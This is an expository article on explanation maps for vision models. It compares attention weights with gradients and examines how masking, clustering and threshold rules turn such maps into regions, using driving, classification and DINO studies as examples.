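# Segmenting attention maps into regions, and how attention-based and gradient-based explanations of vision models compare

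## Attention weights, gradients and visual explanations

An explanation map is a grid of numbers meant to show how much each location in an image mattered to a neural network's output. Researchers usually draw it as a heat map on top of the image, and many call it a saliency map. If the map for an animal classifier highlights the background instead of the animal, a developer has reason to suspect that the classifier picked up the wrong cue.

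Many vision models provide two sources of values for an explanation map: attention weights and gradients. Some models contain attention layers, which compute a weight for every image location whenever they process an image, so mapping the weights takes almost no extra computation. Gradients, which measure how the output would respond to small changes in the input, are available for nearly all vision models. The two kinds of map can look quite different for the same image and prediction. Researchers often also divide the map into separate regions, which requires further choices.

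### Soft attention in a convolutional network

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image and produces a coarser grid, in which every cell holds a list of numbers (a feature vector) describing one part of the picture. An attention layer placed after it sets how much of each cell to pass on. Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, built an early version for writing captions. Their network turned each photograph into a grid of 14 by 14, which makes 196 cells of 512 numbers each. Before every word of the caption, a small network gave each cell a score eᵢ, and a function known as softmax turned the scores into weights:

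αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

The weights are positive and sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three cells become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer multiplies each feature vector by its weight and passes the sum to the caption generator. This is called soft attention, and every cell contributes at least a little to the sum. Xu and colleagues also tried "hard" attention, in which the network draws a single cell at random, with the weights as probabilities, and uses only that cell's feature vector.

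Softmax makes the attention weights sum to one, so a cell can gain weight only if others lose it. Unless all the weights are equal, some cell is brightest even in an image with nothing relevant in it. The published figures are also smoother than the weights they show, because Xu and colleagues enlarged the grid by a factor of 16 and blurred it. They noted that neighbouring cells are computed from heavily overlapping areas of the image.

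Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, used the same idea for steering. Their network reduced each video frame to a grid of 10 by 20 cells, computed 200 weights that sum to one, and predicted how sharply the car should turn. It concatenated the weighted vectors instead of summing them, which improved accuracy. They wanted explanations that passengers, insurers and police could read, but the attention also fell on trees and bushes in the parts of the frame where road signs commonly stand. They argue that an attention layer has to capture everything that might matter, and that later layers determine what does.

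### Vision transformers

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which uses attention throughout instead of a convolutional network. The model cuts the image into square patches. An image of H by W pixels with patches of P by P pixels gives N = HW/P² patches, so a 224 by 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 196, by coincidence the same 14 by 14 grid as in the caption network. The model turns each patch into a vector (768 numbers in the Base version) and adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. It then puts an extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. This token doesn't correspond to any part of the image. All 197 vectors, or tokens, pass through 12 layers. The classifier at the end uses only the class token as input, so information from the patches can affect the answer only by reaching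 that token through attention.

Inside an attention layer, every token produces a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key scores how much the first token should take from the second, and the value is the content that it takes. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer for translating text, gives the whole operation in one line:

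softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and d is the length of a query, which is 64 in the Base vision model. Dividing by √d keeps long vectors from producing very large scores, which would push softmax into a range where its gradients nearly vanish. The softmax gives a 197 by 197 table of weights. Each row sums to one and contains the weights used to combine the values of all tokens into one token's output.

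Each layer runs this operation several times in parallel, with different learned queries, keys and values, and each copy is called a head. The Base model has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, so one image produces 144 tables of weights. To get a raw attention map, one picks a layer, picks a head or averages over the heads, takes the class token's row, drops the weight that the class token gives to itself, and arranges the other 196 numbers in a 14 by 14 square. The same image can therefore have many attention maps, depending on the choice of layer and heads. Rollout multiplies the tables across layers, which removes the need to choose a layer but relies on an assumption about how information travels through the model.

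The attention tables also omit two operations that each layer performs after the attention step: adding its input back in and sending every token through a small nonlinear network. Some newer designs have no suitable table. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested seven transformer variants and found that only the original design exposes a table with a class-token row covering the whole image. Their gradient methods ran on all seven and on a convolutional network.

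### The gradient of a class score

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, explain the plain gradient map by starting from a classifier simple enough to read directly. Suppose the score for "dog" is a weighted sum of pixel values, S = w·I + b. The weight of a pixel then tells how far the score moves when that pixel changes by one unit. A deep network is not linear, but close to one particular image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

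S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

One backward pass through the network, as in training, gives this derivative for every pixel. Simonyan and colleagues took its absolute value and, for colour images, kept the largest value across the three colour channels. The result marks the pixels that "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most". Taking the absolute value removes the derivative's sign, so a pixel whose brightening would raise the dog score looks the same as one whose brightening would lower it.

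A pixel with a large gradient strongly affects the score when it changes, but it doesn't necessarily contribute much to the score. Bastings and Filippova (2020) stress this distinction in *The elephant in the interpretability room*. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) therefore claims too much when it describes a pixel with a high gradient value as one the network is "looking at". For example, if a score is 3x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.9, the gradient is three times larger for x₁, but x₂ contributes 0.9 of the total score of 1.2. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives the correct contributions in this simple case. Bastings and Filippova also note that a well-fitted model's gradients may be close to zero because of saturation. If a network already has more evidence for "dog" than it needs, slightly changing the dog's ear doesn't affect the score, although painting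 out the whole dog would lower it.

### One driving frame, two maps

Kim and Canny's bushes illustrate the difference. In a hypothetical, simplified steering network, each location i holds one number xᵢ, which the later layers turn into a steering contribution sᵢ. The output is the attention-weighted sum y = Σ αᵢsᵢ. The slope is the change in sᵢ per unit change in xᵢ. With the attention weights held fixed for now, the gradient is the weight times the slope. The weights below are invented.

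| Location | Attention weight | Slope | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside bush | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane marking | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Distant bend in the kerb | 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 |

The attention map is brightest on the bush because the layer gives it the most weight. The later layers don't use information about foliage, so a small change to the bush doesn't affect the steering. The gradient map is brightest on the kerb, where a small change affects the steering most. Both maps describe the network correctly, but they show different things.

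In a real network the attention weights depend on the image as well, which adds a term. If each location's score eᵢ depends only on its own xᵢ, the full gradient is

∂y/∂xᵢ = αᵢ [ ∂sᵢ/∂xᵢ + (sᵢ − y) ∂eᵢ/∂xᵢ ]

The added term accounts for how a change in the bush shifts the attention weights. If the bush becomes slightly more sign-like, it draws more attention and takes weight away from the lane marking, so its gradient need not be exactly zero. The attention weight multiplies the whole bracket, so in this one-layer model a location with almost no attention has almost no gradient, provided the slopes stay moderate. This need not hold in a model with twelve layers. Information from one patch can move to a neighbouring patch in layer 3 and from there to the class token in layer 12, so the original patch may get little weight in the last layer and still matter a lot.

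Bastings and Filippova make the same point about text models. Attention weights reflect one stage of the computation, when each vector may already contain information from other inputs, whereas gradient methods typically follow the whole path from input to output. They see no compelling reason to use attention to find the inputs that mattered most. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) similarly argues that, in transformers, the gradient takes in the nonlinear steps and the final classifier, which rollout leaves out. These arguments concern what the quantities measure, and a gradient can still be a poor guide where the model saturates. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) analyzed a simple attention model mathematically and found that attention weights and post-hoc methods (those applied to a finished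 model, including gradients) give quite different results. They judged the post-hoc methods more informative, though they also studied a text classifier.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model's output depended on. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, requires a map to identify every image region that substantially influences the output, and no others. In the driving example, a map would fail this standard if it missed the kerb or highlighted the bush.

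Plausibility is how well a map agrees with what people would mark or look at. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, measure it by comparing maps with recordings of where people looked while identifying the style of historical buildings in Mexico. They consider plausibility as important as faithfulness because a person has to make sense of the map. That is a fair reason to measure both, but a high score on one doesn't guarantee a high score on the other.

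*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses an invented text system, which highlights words as its explanation, to show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful to the model. The system highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who use it make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights tend to accompany correct answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its output. It would be easy to build an image version in which a separate program finds the dog in every photograph and places the heat there. The map would look just as convincing if the classifier had relied on the grass.

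Jacovi and Goldberg hold that people cannot judge faithfulness by eye, because if they understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation. Much of the early evidence for attention maps relied on such judgments. Xu and colleagues reported that their maps matched human intuition very strongly, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues reported that their model attends to regions relevant to the class, but both observations concern plausibility rather than faithfulness.

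A map can mislead even when nobody designed it to. *Feature salience* (2026) trained some image classifiers on data in which a watermark went with one class, some on data in which it carried no information about the class, and some on data without watermarks. On test images with the watermark, all five explanation methods highlighted it prominently for every classifier, including those trained without watermarks. Anyone looking at such a map would probably conclude that the classifier had learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. But two baselines that didn't use the model also highlighted it, which suggests that the maps partly reflect whatever stands out in the image. The watermark may still have affected the classifiers' outputs, since an unfamiliar mark can change an output without being informative.

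Finding out what an output depended on requires changing something, for example by hiding part of the image, and checking whether the output changes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that looking at attention weights without intervening cannot establish causality. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, faithfulness comes in degrees, because any map simplifies the model and so loses information.

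### The source of the numbers and the cut

A soft map gives every location a value. People often want a mask, which marks each location as one to keep or hide, or a region, which is a connected or clustered set of locations taken from the soft map. Choosing how to extract a mask or region is a separate decision from choosing how to compute the soft map.

Simonyan and colleagues segmented a gradient map in 2013. They took the top 5% of pixels as examples of the object and the lowest 30% as examples of the background, used a colour-based segmentation program to assign the rest, and kept the largest connected piece. They added the colour step to capture the whole object, since the gradient might mark only its most distinctive part. The finished mask therefore includes pixels to which the classifier's score was not especially sensitive. That suited their aim of locating objects, but a reader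 who took the mask as a picture of what the classifier used would mistake pixels added by the colour program for pixels marked by the gradient.

Kim and Canny clustered attention weights to obtain regions. Ayyar and colleagues kept only values well above the average. They applied the same threshold rule to attention weights alone and to a hybrid map of attention weights multiplied by gradients, so a difference between the two results comes from the source. If one picture shows clustered attention and another shows thresholded gradients, a reader can't tell from the pictures alone whether they differ because of the source or because of how the regions were selected.

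## Splitting attention into regions and testing each by masking

Kim and Canny could not tell from attention alone which parts of a road scene had affected the steering, because their network also put weight on bushes. So they divided each attention map into regions, masked the regions one at a time, and kept only those whose removal changed the predicted steering.

### From 200 weights to a few regions

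In Kim and Canny's study, five convolutional layers turn each video frame, shrunk to 80 by 160 pixels, into the 10 by 20 grid, with 64 numbers per cell. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from frame to frame, computes the attention weights from that memory and the current grid. It then predicts the inverse of the turning radius, which a formula specific to the car converts into a steering angle.

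To find regions, Kim and Canny first enlarge the grid of attention weights by a factor of eight, back to the size of the frame, and smooth it with a Gaussian blur. The smoothed map has no obvious borders. They scatter 500 random points over it instead of setting a brightness threshold, and a point is more likely to land where attention is high. If the points were scattered over the unsmoothed grid, a cell of average weight would be expected to collect 2.5 points, and a cell with ten times that weight about 25. Each point also gets the time of its frame as a third coordinate, so a car ahead that shifts a little between frames can form a single cluster.

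The clustering algorithm DBSCAN groups the points using a radius and a minimum number of points, both set by the user. Any point with at least that many points inside its radius is a core point. Core points within one radius of each other join the same cluster, so a cluster can grow along a chain of them into any shape. Any other point within the radius of a core point joins that cluster at its edge, and the algorithm leaves out the rest as outliers. Kim and Canny preferred DBSCAN for noisy data because the user doesn't have to choose the number of clusters in advance and stray points in areas of low attention rarely end up in a region.

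The two settings act as a hidden threshold. A larger radius merges neighbouring clusters and a larger minimum count removes faint ones, but Kim and Canny report neither value. The regions also depend on chance. A cell that collects 2.5 points on average will often collect one or four, so scattering the points again over the same map could change the borders of the fainter regions or remove those regions.

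Finally, Kim and Canny draw a convex hull around each cluster in each frame, the outline a rubber band would take if stretched around the points. The hull can include pixels that had little attention, such as the road surface on the inside of a curved lane marking. They set every pixel inside the hull to zero, run the altered frame through the network, and compare the output with that for the original frame. They keep regions that affect the output in the picture shown to the passenger and remove the others, which they call spurious.

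### What the filter removed

Kim and Canny used about 16 hours of driving video from California, more than 1.2 million frames, from three collections: Comma.ai (highway and city, day and night), HCE (about an hour of highway driving from a Hyundai research centre at Berkeley) and Udacity (mostly residential streets). In the unfiltered attention maps, 62% of all regions on Comma.ai and 58% on HCE failed the masking test and were therefore spurious. Kim and Canny give no figure for Udacity.

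They also checked whether the attention layer made the steering worse. The table shows the average steering-angle error on test drives, in degrees. All the networks have the same convolutional layers. The attention column gives the range of errors across three strengths of a penalty that pushes the network to spread its attention more widely.

| Data | Fully connected layers, no attention | Recurrent, no attention | Recurrent, with attention |
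|---|---|---|---|
| Comma.ai | 2.54 | 2.58 | 2.44–2.56 |
| HCE | 1.27 | 1.57 | 1.18–1.25 |
| Udacity | 4.12 | 4.15 | 4.15–4.19 |

With attention, errors are barely higher on Udacity and slightly lower on HCE. The standard deviations, between 1.6 and 5 degrees, are much larger than these differences, so Kim and Canny's claim that attention does not degrade control is reasonable, but the results would not support a claim that it improves control. The errors also don't show whether the filter discarded the right regions, because it works on the picture after the network has steered and so cannot change the steering.

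### Zeroed weights and blackened pixels

In the introduction, Kim and Canny describe masking as setting a region's attention weights to zero, but in the method section they set its pixels to zero. The two interventions can give different results for the same region.

Zeroing a weight removes one cell's feature vector from what the later layers receive. But other cells still carry information from the pixels under that cell, because their fields of view overlap. With the filter sizes and strides in Kim and Canny's design, a cell drawn over an 8 by 8 square depends on an area more than 50 pixels wide, in a frame 80 pixels high. Zeroing the weights of a small region could therefore leave the steering unchanged even if the network relied on what was there.

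Blackening the pixels removes their information from every cell that could have picked it up. But the black polygon also alters the features of all the cells around it, the network computes new attention weights, and a dark shape at the roadside may itself resemble an obstacle. A region can therefore have an effect in this test because of the polygon rather than what it covered.

The 62% and 58% most likely come from blackening pixels. In the conference version of their paper, Kim and Canny say they might consider masking features instead. They write that this would avoid rerunning the convolutional layers for every region, but that the coarse grid would make it hard to separate cars from lane markings. The March 2017 preprint doesn't contain this passage, and neither version compares the two kinds of masking.

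It is also unclear which outcome they measured. The introduction refers to an effect on the network's output, but the method section refers to a drop in prediction performance, meaning a larger error relative to the human driver. Suppose the driver steered 2 degrees and the network predicted 3. If masking a region moves the prediction to 1 degree, the output changes by 2 degrees, but the error is still 1 degree. The region would then count as spurious based on performance, even though it had a large influence on the steering.

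Kim and Canny needed a cut-off for whichever quantity they used, since a continuous output almost always changes by some tiny amount. Neither version of the paper states one. If masking four regions shifted the steering by 0.02, 0.1, 0.4 and 1.5 degrees, a cut-off of 0.05 degrees would make one region spurious, and a cut-off of 0.5 degrees would make three spurious. Without the cut-off, the published shares can't be compared with those of another study. Kim and Canny also don't report how often randomly placed hulls of the same size would pass the test, so it is unclear how much better than chance attention was at finding influential regions. They don't compare their filtered maps with gradient maps either.

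### From no effect to no influence

The argument for discarding a region has two assumptions and one observation:

1. Masking the region removes what the network took from it and does nothing else.
2. If the region influenced the prediction, removing it by itself would change the prediction appreciably.
3. Masking the region did not change the prediction appreciably.

Concluding that a region had no influence requires observing that masking it barely changes the model's output, and assuming both that masking removes the region cleanly and that an influential region shows its influence when removed by itself. The observation is easy to check once a cut-off is set. The first assumption is doubtful when masking blackens pixels, because this can make the image unlike anything in the training data, as White, Ngan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations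 With Overdetermination*. This disturbance usually adds an effect, though, so the typical error is to keep a region that should be discarded. The second assumption is a more serious problem because it fails whenever the image contains a substitute for the masked region.

Suppose a lane marking and a kerb each indicate a turn of 4 degrees, and masking either one changes its value to 0. The table compares a network that steers by the larger of the two values with one that steers by the smaller.

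| The network steers by | Both visible | Marking masked | Kerb masked | Both masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the larger value | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| the smaller value | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the larger-value rule, masking either cue alone doesn't change the output, because the other still indicates 4 degrees. The filter therefore discards both and leaves an empty map, even though the car would drive straight without them. Under the smaller-value rule, the filter correctly keeps both cues.

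Testing every combination of regions would catch the error, but eight regions would need 255 tests instead of eight. A faster check is to mask all the discarded regions together. If the steering then changes, some of them probably mattered, though a larger black area also disturbs the network more. Leaving each discarded region black while testing the next would retain one of the two cues, but which one would depend on the order of testing.

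A gradient map doesn't solve the problem either, because it would show only one of the two redundant cues. If the marking indicates 4 degrees and the kerb 3.9, small changes to the marking affect the output but small changes to the kerb don't, so the gradient is one for the marking and zero for the kerb.

A recurrent network can also replace the masked information with what it stored from earlier frames, so it may still steer correctly when the filter hides a bend only in the current frame.

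### How often images contain substitutes

Philosophers call this situation causal overdetermination, and White and colleagues illustrate it with a firing squad in which each shot alone would have killed. Their method for detecting it in medical images uses a generative network to produce a healthy version of a diseased X-ray, swaps segments between the two versions, and fits an equation that predicts the classifier's response from which segments are diseased.

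In one chest X-ray with fluid around the lung, the equation gives −4.9 for the fully healthy version, a disease probability of about 0.01. Putting back a single diseased segment adds 11.7, which raises the total to 6.8, past the 4.6 needed for a probability of 0.99. A different segment is also enough by itself. To get the diseased image classified as healthy, White and colleagues had to replace four segments together, which lowered the classifier's probability to 0.09. A test that removed one segment at a time would have had trouble finding any of these four. The claim that one segment is enough comes from the fitted equation, which only approximates the classifier, although its estimate for the four-segment replacement was off by 0.01.

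*One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) defines a minimal sufficient explanation as a smallest set of image squares that preserves more than 90% of the classifier's confidence in the full image. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports a search for such sets in 5,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with each image divided into 49 squares. About 30% of the images had more than one set, counting two sets as different if they shared at most one square. A possible objection from *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) is that when a classifier has little confidence in the full image, even a high percentage of that confidence is easy to reach, so many uninformative combinations will reach it.

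In *ViT-CX*, a paper on vision transformers, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) masked each ImageNet validation image in dozens of ways and recorded the score for the predicted class. The average score stayed above 0.9 for 21% of the images, which they interpret as widespread overdetermination. However, their masks are soft and dim many pixels without hiding them completely, so faintly visible content may have raised some of those scores.

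None of these figures concerns steering networks. But roads have many matching cues, such as the two edges of a lane, and Kim and Canny report no test in which they masked several regions at once. Some unknown share of the regions in their 62% and 58% may therefore be substitutes for one another.

### Necessary and sufficient regions

The redundancy example shows that a region can matter by being sufficient for the classification or by being necessary for it. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) defines both properties. A set of pixels is sufficient if the classifier still gives the original class when everything else is masked, and necessary if masking only that set changes the class. Both definitions require the set to be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would meet the same condition. A complete set is both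 sufficient and necessary.

If the model steers by the larger value, the marking and the kerb are each sufficient, but only the two together are necessary. Each cue is necessary when the model steers by the smaller value, and only the pair is sufficient. Kim and Canny's filter selects single regions that are necessary. Under the theory of causation that Kelly and Chockler use, the redundant pair in the first case is a cause of the output and each member is part of that cause, so it would be a mistake to discard both as spurious.

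The opposite test keeps one region and hides the rest. *PaCa-ViT* (2022) introduces a vision transformer that learns to group patches into clusters, and uses this test to select the important clusters. For each cluster, the procedure keeps the locations with above-average scores, blanks out the others, and checks whether the model still predicts the correct class. This test would keep both redundant cues, but it would miss both cues under the smaller-value rule, since neither can produce the turn alone. Removing regions and isolating them therefore go wrong in opposite cases. A region that fails both tests is more likely to be spurious than one that fails only one, though it may still contribute as one of several weak cues.

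Sufficiency is also a weaker property than it may seem, because a region can preserve the predicted class without preserving the classifier's confidence. Kelly and Chockler found sufficient sets averaging about 4% of the image across three classifiers. In one photograph of a washbasin, the sufficient set gave the right class with a confidence of only 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the full image. Sets that were complete and also reproduced the original confidence averaged about 53% of the image. The size of the region that explains a classification therefore depends on which properties it must have. The reported sizes are approximate because finding an exact minimal set is computationally intractable and the search relies on a ranking of the pixels.

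A set of pixels that is sufficient on its own may no longer be enough when more of the image is uncovered. In an example from Kelly and Chockler, a classifier recognized a ladybird from a small set of pixels. Uncovering at most 20 more pixels changed its answer to a newt, and it classified the full photograph as a ladybird again. A single keep-only test therefore shows that a set is sufficient only against the masked background used in that test.

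### Training a driving model to attend sparsely

A model can also be trained to produce attention maps that need less filtering afterwards. In *Attentional Bottleneck*, Kim and Bansal (2020) tried this at the self-driving car company Waymo with ChauffeurNet, a model that predicts the car's next positions from an overhead drawing of the scene instead of camera images. The drawing has separate layers for the lanes, traffic lights, other road users and intended route. When they added ordinary soft attention, the attention maps were vague, covering everything that might matter, and the predicted positions became less accurate.

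Their design passes the attention-weighted features, together with a code for each location, through a small network and pools the results over all locations into a single vector. This bottleneck vector can't hold a copy of the whole scene, so training pushes the attention towards a few useful places. Road layout doesn't compress well into one vector, so a second branch passes dense information like this directly to the model, without attention.

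Kim and Bansal measured sparsity by the entropy of the weights, −Σ αᵢ log αᵢ, which is low when a few locations hold most of the weight. On their 50-by-50 grid, perfectly even attention has an entropy of 7.8 (with natural logarithms), and attention split equally among five cells has an entropy of 1.6. The bottleneck model, trained on data from about 60 days of driving, produced much sparser maps than ordinary attention and predicted positions slightly more accurately than the original ChauffeurNet. However, adding the location code made the maps sparser but the predictions slightly worse.

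A sparse map is easier to read, but the second branch, which has no attention, limits what one can conclude from it. A lane boundary that is dark on the map may still have affected the car's path through that branch. Bright regions are not necessarily influential either. Kim and Bansal edited some scenes and found that the attention moved sensibly, for instance shifting to a stop sign when they deleted the vehicles ahead. This shows that the attention responds to the scene, but they did not measure how much each highlighted object changed the car's path. They also show failures in which the map did not highlight oncoming lanes at an intersection, and say that either the model missed the cue or it used the cue without the map showing it.

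Sparse training may also change how a model uses redundant cues. When two cues are equally useful, a tight bottleneck encourages the model to use only one. The model's map would then be accurate for that model, but it would not explain a model trained without the bottleneck.

### Training a classifier on masked images

Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, place the mask before the classifier, so that the masked prediction has to come from the masked image. One network looks at the image x and produces a mask M with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Random noise N, with the same mean and spread as the image, replaces whatever the mask hides:

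masked image = M · x + (1 − M) · N

The classifier, a ResNet-18 convolutional network, processes both the masked and the whole image, and it trains together with the masking network on the sum of five losses. Two penalize wrong classes, one for each version of the image. A third keeps the classifier's internal vectors for the two versions similar, and a fourth discourages abrupt differences between neighbouring mask values. The last, a sparsity loss, pushes the mask values towards a distribution concentrated near 0 and 1, because a simple penalty on their sum would let the masking network dim the whole image evenly instead of selecting parts of it. Without the sparsity loss, the masks on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs, turned almost uniformly white.

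The table shows how often the classifier's first choice was correct, in per cent.

| Images | Ordinary ResNet-18 | New model, whole image | New model, masked image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 75.47 | 73.81 | 67.04 |
| ImageNet | 70.22 | 69.76 | 68.02 |
| Lung CT | 71.95 | 71.20 | 71.22 |
| Brain MRI | 88.16 | 87.07 | 86.02 |
| Abdominal ultrasound | 95.80 | 95.80 | 95.24 |

Masking lowers accuracy by at most about two percentage points, except on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, however, the average mask value was about one half, so the classifier still received a large part of the picture, far more than the 4% that Kelly and Chockler found sufficient for other classifiers. On ultrasound scans, the black surroundings already satisfied the sparsity loss, and the mask often kept the whole central part of the scan.

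Formby and colleagues also tested the masks as explanations of the prediction from the whole image. They added pixels to a noise image in the order the mask ranked them, removed them from the original in the same order, and averaged the classifier's confidence over the steps of each process. They compared the masks with occlusion, which ranks locations by sliding a cover across the image and recording the drop in confidence. On 500 ImageNet images, the masks scored 57.46 and occlusion 57.20 for adding pixels, where higher is better, but this difference is too small to mean much. For removing pixels, where lower is better, the masks scored 16.01 and occlusion 18.66. This result favours the masks, but occlusion was the only method they were compared with, and the classifier had been trained on images with the same kind of noise.

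In a more practical test, on ImageNet photographs with swapped backgrounds, the ordinary classifier got 57.23% right. The new model got 57.31% right on whole images and 59.97% on masked ones. The masks apparently removed some of the misleading background, although the gain is under three points.

Training with noise partly solves the problem of clean removal, since hidden areas are no longer unfamiliar to the classifier. But it creates another possible leak. The network that draws the mask receives the whole image, so the mask's outline might itself convey the class. In an example from Xie and colleagues, their transformer still recognized a goldfish with a score of 0.973 after a mask had blacked out the fish and left its silhouette. Noise removed the effect, but unlike Formby and colleagues, they had not trained the classifier together with its masks.

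Formby and colleagues say that their masks identify features sufficient for a prediction, not everything that contributed to it. They suggest comparing the masked and unmasked predictions. If the two disagree, information outside the mask affected the unmasked prediction. If they agree, the researchers treat the visible regions as sufficient for the decision. However, the predictions can agree even when the mask hides another sufficient region. In the example of the lane marking and the kerb, a mask that kept only the marking would leave the steering at 4 degrees, the same as the unmasked prediction, but it would hide the kerb, which could have produced the same turn by itself.

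## Rules for turning attention weights into masks

Formby and colleagues' network learns to produce masks during training. An attention map from an already trained model comes without a mask, so someone has to decide which weights are high enough to keep. The usual method is a threshold rule, which can be stated in one line and is simpler than Kim and Canny's clustering of random points. Different threshold rules can select very different parts of the same map.

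### The rules

Let α₁, …, α_N be the weights that the class token gives to the N patches, rescaled to sum to one. Their mean μ is then 1/N, and their standard deviation is σ = √(Σ(αᵢ − μ)² / N).

| Rule | Patches in the mask | What stays the same for every image |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | all with αᵢ ≥ t | the lowest weight allowed |
| Fixed area | the qN patches with the highest weights | the size of the mask |
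| Fixed mass | the fewest patches, taken from the highest weight down, whose weights add up to at least p | the share of attention inside the mask |
| Mean plus K standard deviations | all with αᵢ > μ + Kσ | the distance from the average, in standard deviations |

A fixed cut-off doesn't carry over from one model to another. With 196 patches, the average weight is about 0.005, so a cut-off of 0.01 is about twice the average. If the patches are 8 pixels wide instead of 16, the same image has 784 patches, and 0.01 is nearly eight times the average.

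The fixed-area rule with q = 20% keeps 39 of 196 patches whether the photograph shows a distant bird or a cathedral. The mass rule adapts to how concentrated the attention is. With p = 60%, it keeps 118 patches if all weights are equal but only three if three patches hold 60% of the weight.

Ayyar and colleagues' threshold, which keeps values well above the average, belongs with the last rule in the table. This rule limits the size of the mask. By Cantelli's inequality, at most 1/(1 + K²) of any set of numbers can lie K or more standard deviations above their mean. For K = 2 that is one fifth, so the mask can never hold more than 39 of 196 patches. The mask can also be empty. Suppose an object fills half the image and its 98 patches share all the attention equally. Each of these patches has a weight of 2/196, the mean and the standard deviation are both 1/196, and the cut-off is 3/196, which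 no patch reaches.

Grouping the kept patches into connected components divides a mask into regions. Two kept patches belong to the same component if a chain of adjacent kept patches links them. This requires choosing whether patches that touch only at a corner count as adjacent (eight neighbours) or not (four neighbours), and whether to drop very small components.

### One object on 196 patches

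Suppose an object covers ten patches, each with a weight of 0.03, and the other 186 patches share the remaining 0.70 equally, about 0.0038 each. The object stands out clearly because each of its patches has about eight times the weight of any other patch.

The 60%-mass rule first selects the ten object patches, which hold 0.30 of the attention. Reaching 0.60 takes another 80 patches from the background, at 0.0038 each, so the mask has 90 patches. The top 20% rule keeps the ten object patches and 29 background patches. The last rule sets the threshold at the mean plus two standard deviations. The standard deviation is 0.0058, so the threshold is 0.0166 and the mask contains exactly the ten object patches.

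Now suppose one background patch has a weight of 0.20, for reasons the next section explains. The object patches fall to 0.02 each, and the other 185 background patches share 0.60. Each object patch still has six times the weight of an ordinary background patch, but the 0.20 patch accounts for 93% of the variance and raises the standard deviation to 0.0144. The cut-off of mean plus two standard deviations rises to 0.034, so the mask contains only that background patch and none of the object.

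The table compares the rules on both maps. Overlap, also called Jaccard similarity or intersection over union, is the number of patches in both the mask and the object divided by the number in at least one of them. It is 1 for a perfect match.

| Rule | Patches kept, no bright patch | Overlap | Patches kept, one bright patch | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value 0.01 | 10 | 1.00 | 11 | 0.91 |
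| Top 20% | 39 | 0.26 | 39 | 0.26 |
| 60% of mass | 90 | 0.11 | 73 | 0.14 |
| 80% of mass | 143 | 0.07 | 135 | 0.07 |
| Mean + 1 standard deviation | 10 | 1.00 | 11 | 0.91 |
| Mean + 2 standard deviations | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.00 |

The mass rule looks bad here because the object is small and the dim background is large. The bright patch slightly improves its result, but takes the mean plus two standard deviations from perfect to useless. Lowering K to 1 recovers the object, but only narrowly, since the cut-off is then 0.0195 and the object patches have 0.02.

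One could also delete the bright patch and recompute the threshold from the other 195. It falls to 0.0115 for K = 2, and the ten object patches return to the mask. But this requires knowing that the bright patch is spurious, which a threshold rule cannot determine.

Grouping helps in some of these cases. If the ten object patches form a block and the bright patch lies elsewhere, the mean plus one standard deviation gives a region of ten patches and a region of one, and a minimum size of three removes the bright patch. The same minimum size applied after the mean plus two standard deviations leaves an empty mask. Grouping does little with the 60%-mass rule because almost half of the grid is in the mask. If the background patches in the mask are scattered at random, fewer than one in a hundred will have no kept patch among their eight neighbours. Most of the mask is therefore likely to merge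 into a few large regions, with the object inside one of them.

### DINO and the outlines of objects

The 60% share comes from work on DINO, a method for training vision transformers without labels. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) trained a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher" on different crops of the same photograph. The teacher is a running average of the student's earlier versions. They noticed that the class token's attention in the last layer often traced the objects in a picture, although the training data didn't identify any objects.

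To measure this, they thresholded the attention maps to keep 60% of the mass and compared the resulting masks with hand-drawn object outlines in PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard set of photographs. The table gives the overlap, multiplied by 100, for a small vision transformer with six heads per layer.

| Patch size | Random weights | Trained with labels | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 22.0 | 27.3 | 45.9 |
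| 8 pixels | 21.8 | 23.7 | 44.7 |

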